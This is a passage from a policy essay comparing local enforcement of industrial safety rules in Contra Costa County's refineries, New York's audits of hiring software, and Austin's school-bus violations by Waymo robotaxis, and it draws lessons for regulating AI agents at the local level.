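
### The Chevron fire of 2012

On 6 August 2012 a pipe carrying hot, diesel-like oil failed at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The oil partly vaporised into a large cloud, which engulfed 19 employees and caught fire. All 19 narrowly escaped serious injury. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment over the following weeks.

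The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot issue fines, found that sulphur compounds had slowly corroded and thinned the pipe. The board's *Status Change Summary Contra Costa County (Chevron R06)* describes a "serious gap" in the oversight the city and county needed to detect this kind of damage. City and county auditors had visited the refinery for years and asked more than 400 questions each time, but the ordinances did not require a review of the ways a plant's pipes and vessels can wear out.

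The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also blamed a shortage of money and staff. According to its *Status Change Summary CCC (Chevron R25)*, the county could not afford enough highly qualified people to oversee its refineries. Between 2014 and 2018, the county raised engineers' salaries to between $119,100 and $143,909, similar to what chemical engineers earned elsewhere in the area. It also agreed to review local pay before each round of wage negotiations.

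Richmond's ordinance had been slightly weaker than the county's. In 2010 the city had still not adopted the county's 2006 amendments, which included the duty to assess safety culture. Matching local laws can easily diverge like this because each council has to pass every amendment separately.

The county amended its ordinance again in June 2014. Plants now had to report common safety indicators, such as leaks and overdue inspections, and to check whether their safeguards were adequate. They also had to look for safer designs more often, for example after an accident investigation recommended a major change, and to adopt them wherever feasible.

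These amendments did not fully close the gap that had mattered at Chevron. California closed it in October 2017, when new state rules required refineries to review how their equipment might corrode, crack or wear. Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2021) says the state developed these rules from the county's ordinance. In 2021, Cheung noted that the county's own rules still did not include these reviews.

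This is a good example of Elinor Ostrom's polycentric governance. The county tried an approach, a federal body found a gap in it after a fire, and the state extended a corrected version to all 17 of California's refineries, but not until five years after the fire.

A local rule can also cover gaps in state rules. The Marathon refinery in Martinez and the Phillips 66 refinery in Rodeo have switched to making renewable fuels. According to Contra Costa Health's *CalARP Program 4 (for petroleum refineries)*, the state's refinery rules no longer apply to them because they don't process petroleum, but the county's ordinance still applies.

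### Martinez since 2022

The record has worsened since Cheung's count ended. PBF Energy bought the former Shell refinery in Martinez in 2020. Over Thanksgiving in 2022, it released 20 to 24 tons of used catalyst, a dust containing metals, over nearby neighbourhoods. Contra Costa Health's *Martinez Refining Company Oversight* says the company did not notify the authorities. The county set up an oversight committee that included residents, and temporarily advised people not to eat food grown in soil the dust might have contaminated.

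By December 2023, Contra Costa County had documented 21 releases or spills at the Martinez refinery within a year. In a letter to the refinery's manager, the county demanded access to any part of the site at any time, records of postponed maintenance and near misses, and interviews with workers without managers in the room (Contra Costa Health, *Contra Costa Supervisors Meet with Martinez Refinery Management About Safety Concerns*, 2023). It gave the company five days to hand over the documents. Few local authorities could make such demands, because few have the legal power to enforce them or anyone who could interpret the records.

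The county also inspected the refinery without notice that month. It reviewed five of the refinery's safety programmes and found nothing that needed immediate or short-term action, Contra Costa Health reported. A full audit followed in early 2024.

On 1 February 2025 the refinery caught fire. The fire burned for three days, and the refinery shut down for months. The county hired JEM Advisors to investigate. According to the firm's draft report, *Independent Incident Investigation/Root Cause Analysis of the Martinez Refining Company LLC* (2025), two contract workers were supposed to open a joint in a section of pipe that operators had emptied and sealed off. They instead began opening a joint on the wrong side of the valve, where oil at about 630°F was flowing. The oil ignited within a minute.

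The refinery had several safeguards against this mistake, and they all failed:

- A tag marked the correct joint, and supervisors had pointed it out several times, once with a laser pointer.
- An operator was supposed to be present when the workers first opened the pipe, but they started without calling him.
- The work permit needed renewing if a job did not start within 90 minutes. This one started after about 115, and nobody renewed it.
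- The workers' own safety analysis did not mention the danger of opening the wrong joint, and no supervisor reviewed it.
- Insulation around the wrong joint stopped them from using their power tools. They switched to hand tools.

Nearly all of these safeguards were procedures, the weakest of Sawyer's four groups. The investigators concluded that the refinery's supervision was inadequate for the contractors it was using. They also blamed a state law that made experienced contractors harder to hire.

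The county's inspectors had visited the same refinery about 14 months before the fire. No inspector could have foreseen which joint two workers would open on a Saturday afternoon, so the fire isn't evidence that they did a bad job. But it does show how little inspectors can learn from written programmes about whether people follow them. The retailer in the earlier example has the same problem if its staff approve every deletion without reading it.

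The investigation was fairly open. JEM Advisors revised the report in response to comments from the oversight committee and a public hearing. But the investigators started two months after the fire and signed a confidentiality agreement with the refinery. They also based their timeline on one written by the company, although they checked the main points in interviews.

The other accident that seems to meet the definition of level III happened at the converted Marathon plant in November 2023, when a furnace tube burst and an operator suffered third-degree burns over 80% of his body. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) put the damage at about $350 million. By the county's own count, in 2019, before the conversion, this refinery had 148 of the 183 overdue recommendations from hazard analyses at all eight plants under the two ordinances. Nobody has shown that any of these overdue recommendations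 led to the accident, but publishing such figures at least lets outsiders see which plants are falling behind.

After the accident, the county commissioned a safety culture review, which found the plant "seemingly constrained by shortcomings" in managing safety and ranked it below industry benchmarks on some measures (Claycord, 2025). In November 2026, the state also fined Marathon for not properly training all the people who replaced its locked-out workers (Gross, 2026, *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations*).

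### Who punishes the refineries?

The county has relied much more on persuasion than on punishment. Its 2022 report records no legal action or penalties under the ordinance that year. The largest recent penalty in Martinez came from other authorities. In February 2026 the district attorney and the regional air regulator won a $10 million judgment against PBF's refinery, according to CBS News' *Bay Area refinery to pay $10 million penalty for multiple health, safety*. The judgment covered violations from 2020 to 2024, including the dust release, but not the 2025 fire.

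The county has also been slow to extend the ordinance. In 2019 a fire at a fuel storage site in Crockett forced residents to stay indoors. The ordinance did not cover the site, and the county did not extend it to such sites until September 2024. Even then, the county could add only three, according to Contra Costa Health's *Contra Costa Board of Supervisors Expands Industrial Safety Ordinance* (2024). Five more were in Richmond and Martinez, whose city councils would have to pass their own versions.

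In July 2026 the county moved the programme from its health department to the fire district. More than a day after a small spill at Chevron that month, the fire district had posted nothing about it on its website, according to Richmond Confidential's *Chevron says it ‘quickly stopped’ gasoline mixture that spilled into San Francisco* (2026). Residents called for stronger enforcement and more openness about risks at an October meeting described in Gross's *Northern California Community Wants Stronger Oversight of Dangerous Refineries Nearby* (2026).

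The state rules that grew out of the ordinance are now also in dispute. According to CalMatters' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026), legislators were advancing a union-backed bill, SB 966, in August 2026. The bill would write the existing refinery protections into state law, and the industry opposed it.

### New York's audits of hiring software

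New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies much more directly to AI but gives officials far fewer means of enforcement. Employers may use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools in advance. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

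The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied with the law and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

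In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 with a published audit and 13 with the required notice. The roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used an automated tool and others may have used one the law doesn't cover. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city interprets this narrowly, so a tool whose score is one factor among several equal ones is exempt.

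The employer decides whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer has no tool or is hiding one, a problem county inspectors don't have with refineries. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty null compliance.

The city's own checks missed many possible violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, published a review of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department could have followed these up, though for the reasons above they were not proven breaches.

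The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received only two. Applicants whom a tool rejects may never learn that the employer used one, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply. Those who tried to complain might not have reached the department, since the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject.

Published audits have limits. Under the city's rules, an auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer can also sometimes rely on figures pooled from several employers that use the same tool. If the tool works fairly at four large companies and badly at a fifth, the pooled ratio may still look fair. The audit also doesn't test how well the tool identifies people who can do the job.

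The department broadly accepted the comptroller's recommendations, which included training the helpline's staff and looking for violations without waiting for complaints. These changes would help, but they could not fill every gap in the law. Employers still don't have to register their tools, so the department has no list of employers to inspect.

### Austin's school buses and Waymo

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Many of the Austin school district's buses have cameras that record drivers who don't. In autumn 2025, the cameras repeatedly recorded driverless cars operated by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, failing to stop.

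In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, the district listed 19 such violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district said five had happened in November, after Waymo told it that a software update had dealt with the problem. It asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils, but Waymo declined.

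The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had opened an investigation in October after a similar incident in Atlanta. On 3 December it sent Waymo detailed questions about the Austin cases. Waymo then filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a software update, which the company had already installed by 17 November.

The fix did not fully work. The district kept recording violations after that date, and the total had passed 20 by January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. The district's count does not include the buses that the cars correctly stopped for, so it cannot show whether Waymo was worse than human drivers, many of whom also pass stopped buses. But the continued violations showed that the company's assurances were premature.

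The district had better evidence than New York had on hiring tools, even though no software engineers worked on its case. Anyone watching the video could see the bus's lights and the car going past. But the district could only issue a ticket for each violation. A ticket is a trivial cost to a company of Waymo's size, and paying it doesn't change the software in its cars.

Austin could do little more, because a 2017 Texas law preempts local rules on automated vehicles. The city could not suspend Waymo's service, keep its cars away from buses at certain hours or demand a test before they returned. A 2025 law created a state permit for driverless cars and gave the state's motor vehicle department, but not cities, the power to suspend it.

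### What made local enforcement work

| | Contra Costa's refineries | New York's hiring tools | Austin's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Enter plants, require corrections, investigate accidents | Fine employers that lack an audit or notice | Ticket each violation, with no control over the service |
| Staff | Eight specialist engineers in 2021 | Consumer-protection officials | School district staff who review video |
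| Information | Plans, records, interviews and site visits | Complaints and employers' websites | Cameras on buses |
| Results | Far fewer of the worst accidents until 2022, for several possible reasons | Few published audits, and officials missed most possible violations | Clear evidence and a federal recall, but more violations |

These cases suggest that a clear scope matters more than a heavy fine. Contra Costa can name every plant that its ordinance covers, whereas New York doesn't know which employers use a hiring tool and wouldn't find out by raising its fines. Still, three cases can't prove which of these differences mattered most, especially as refineries, hiring software and cars have little in common.

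Local authorities need experts to enforce only some rules. Austin did not need an engineer to see a car pass a bus, and a city could check without one whether a delivery robot stays off pavements where it is banned. But preventing the Chevron fire required someone who understood pipe corrosion, and the county's engineers were not looking for it. A local authority that cannot hire specialists would do better to write rules about behaviour that anyone can observe, and leave rules about the machine's internal workings to a larger government.

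Fees can pay for specialists without making them depend on a company's goodwill. The reform in Gujarat relied on the same principle by paying auditors from a central fund. Contra Costa still had trouble paying engineers enough, so a fee helps only if it is high enough for the authority to compete with the industry for staff.

The county differs most clearly from the two cities in its right to inspect. Through inspection, it discovered that Chevron had recorded a change as done without making it, which no outsider could have learned from a website or a camera. The Martinez fire shows that the right to inspect does not guarantee safety.

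A city could copy much of this for AI systems that local organisations use. It might require hospitals, landlords and large employers to register any AI agent that can act without approval, charge a fee based on the harm the agent could do, and send an inspector to check its permissions and logs. At the retailer, the inspector could try to make the agent delete a test record that has no backup. State law would have to allow such a rule, and in some states it would not.

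Frontier developers are much harder for local authorities to regulate. Unlike a refinery, a training run can move outside a local inspector's jurisdiction, and new models appear too often for an audit every three years to be enough. The county also struggled to match industry pay for chemical engineers, and AI companies pay their researchers far more.

The harm an escaped model could do also can't be judged by distance in the way that the danger from a plant can. Contra Costa charges a plant more when its largest tank is close to the fence, because the people just beyond the fence are in the most danger.
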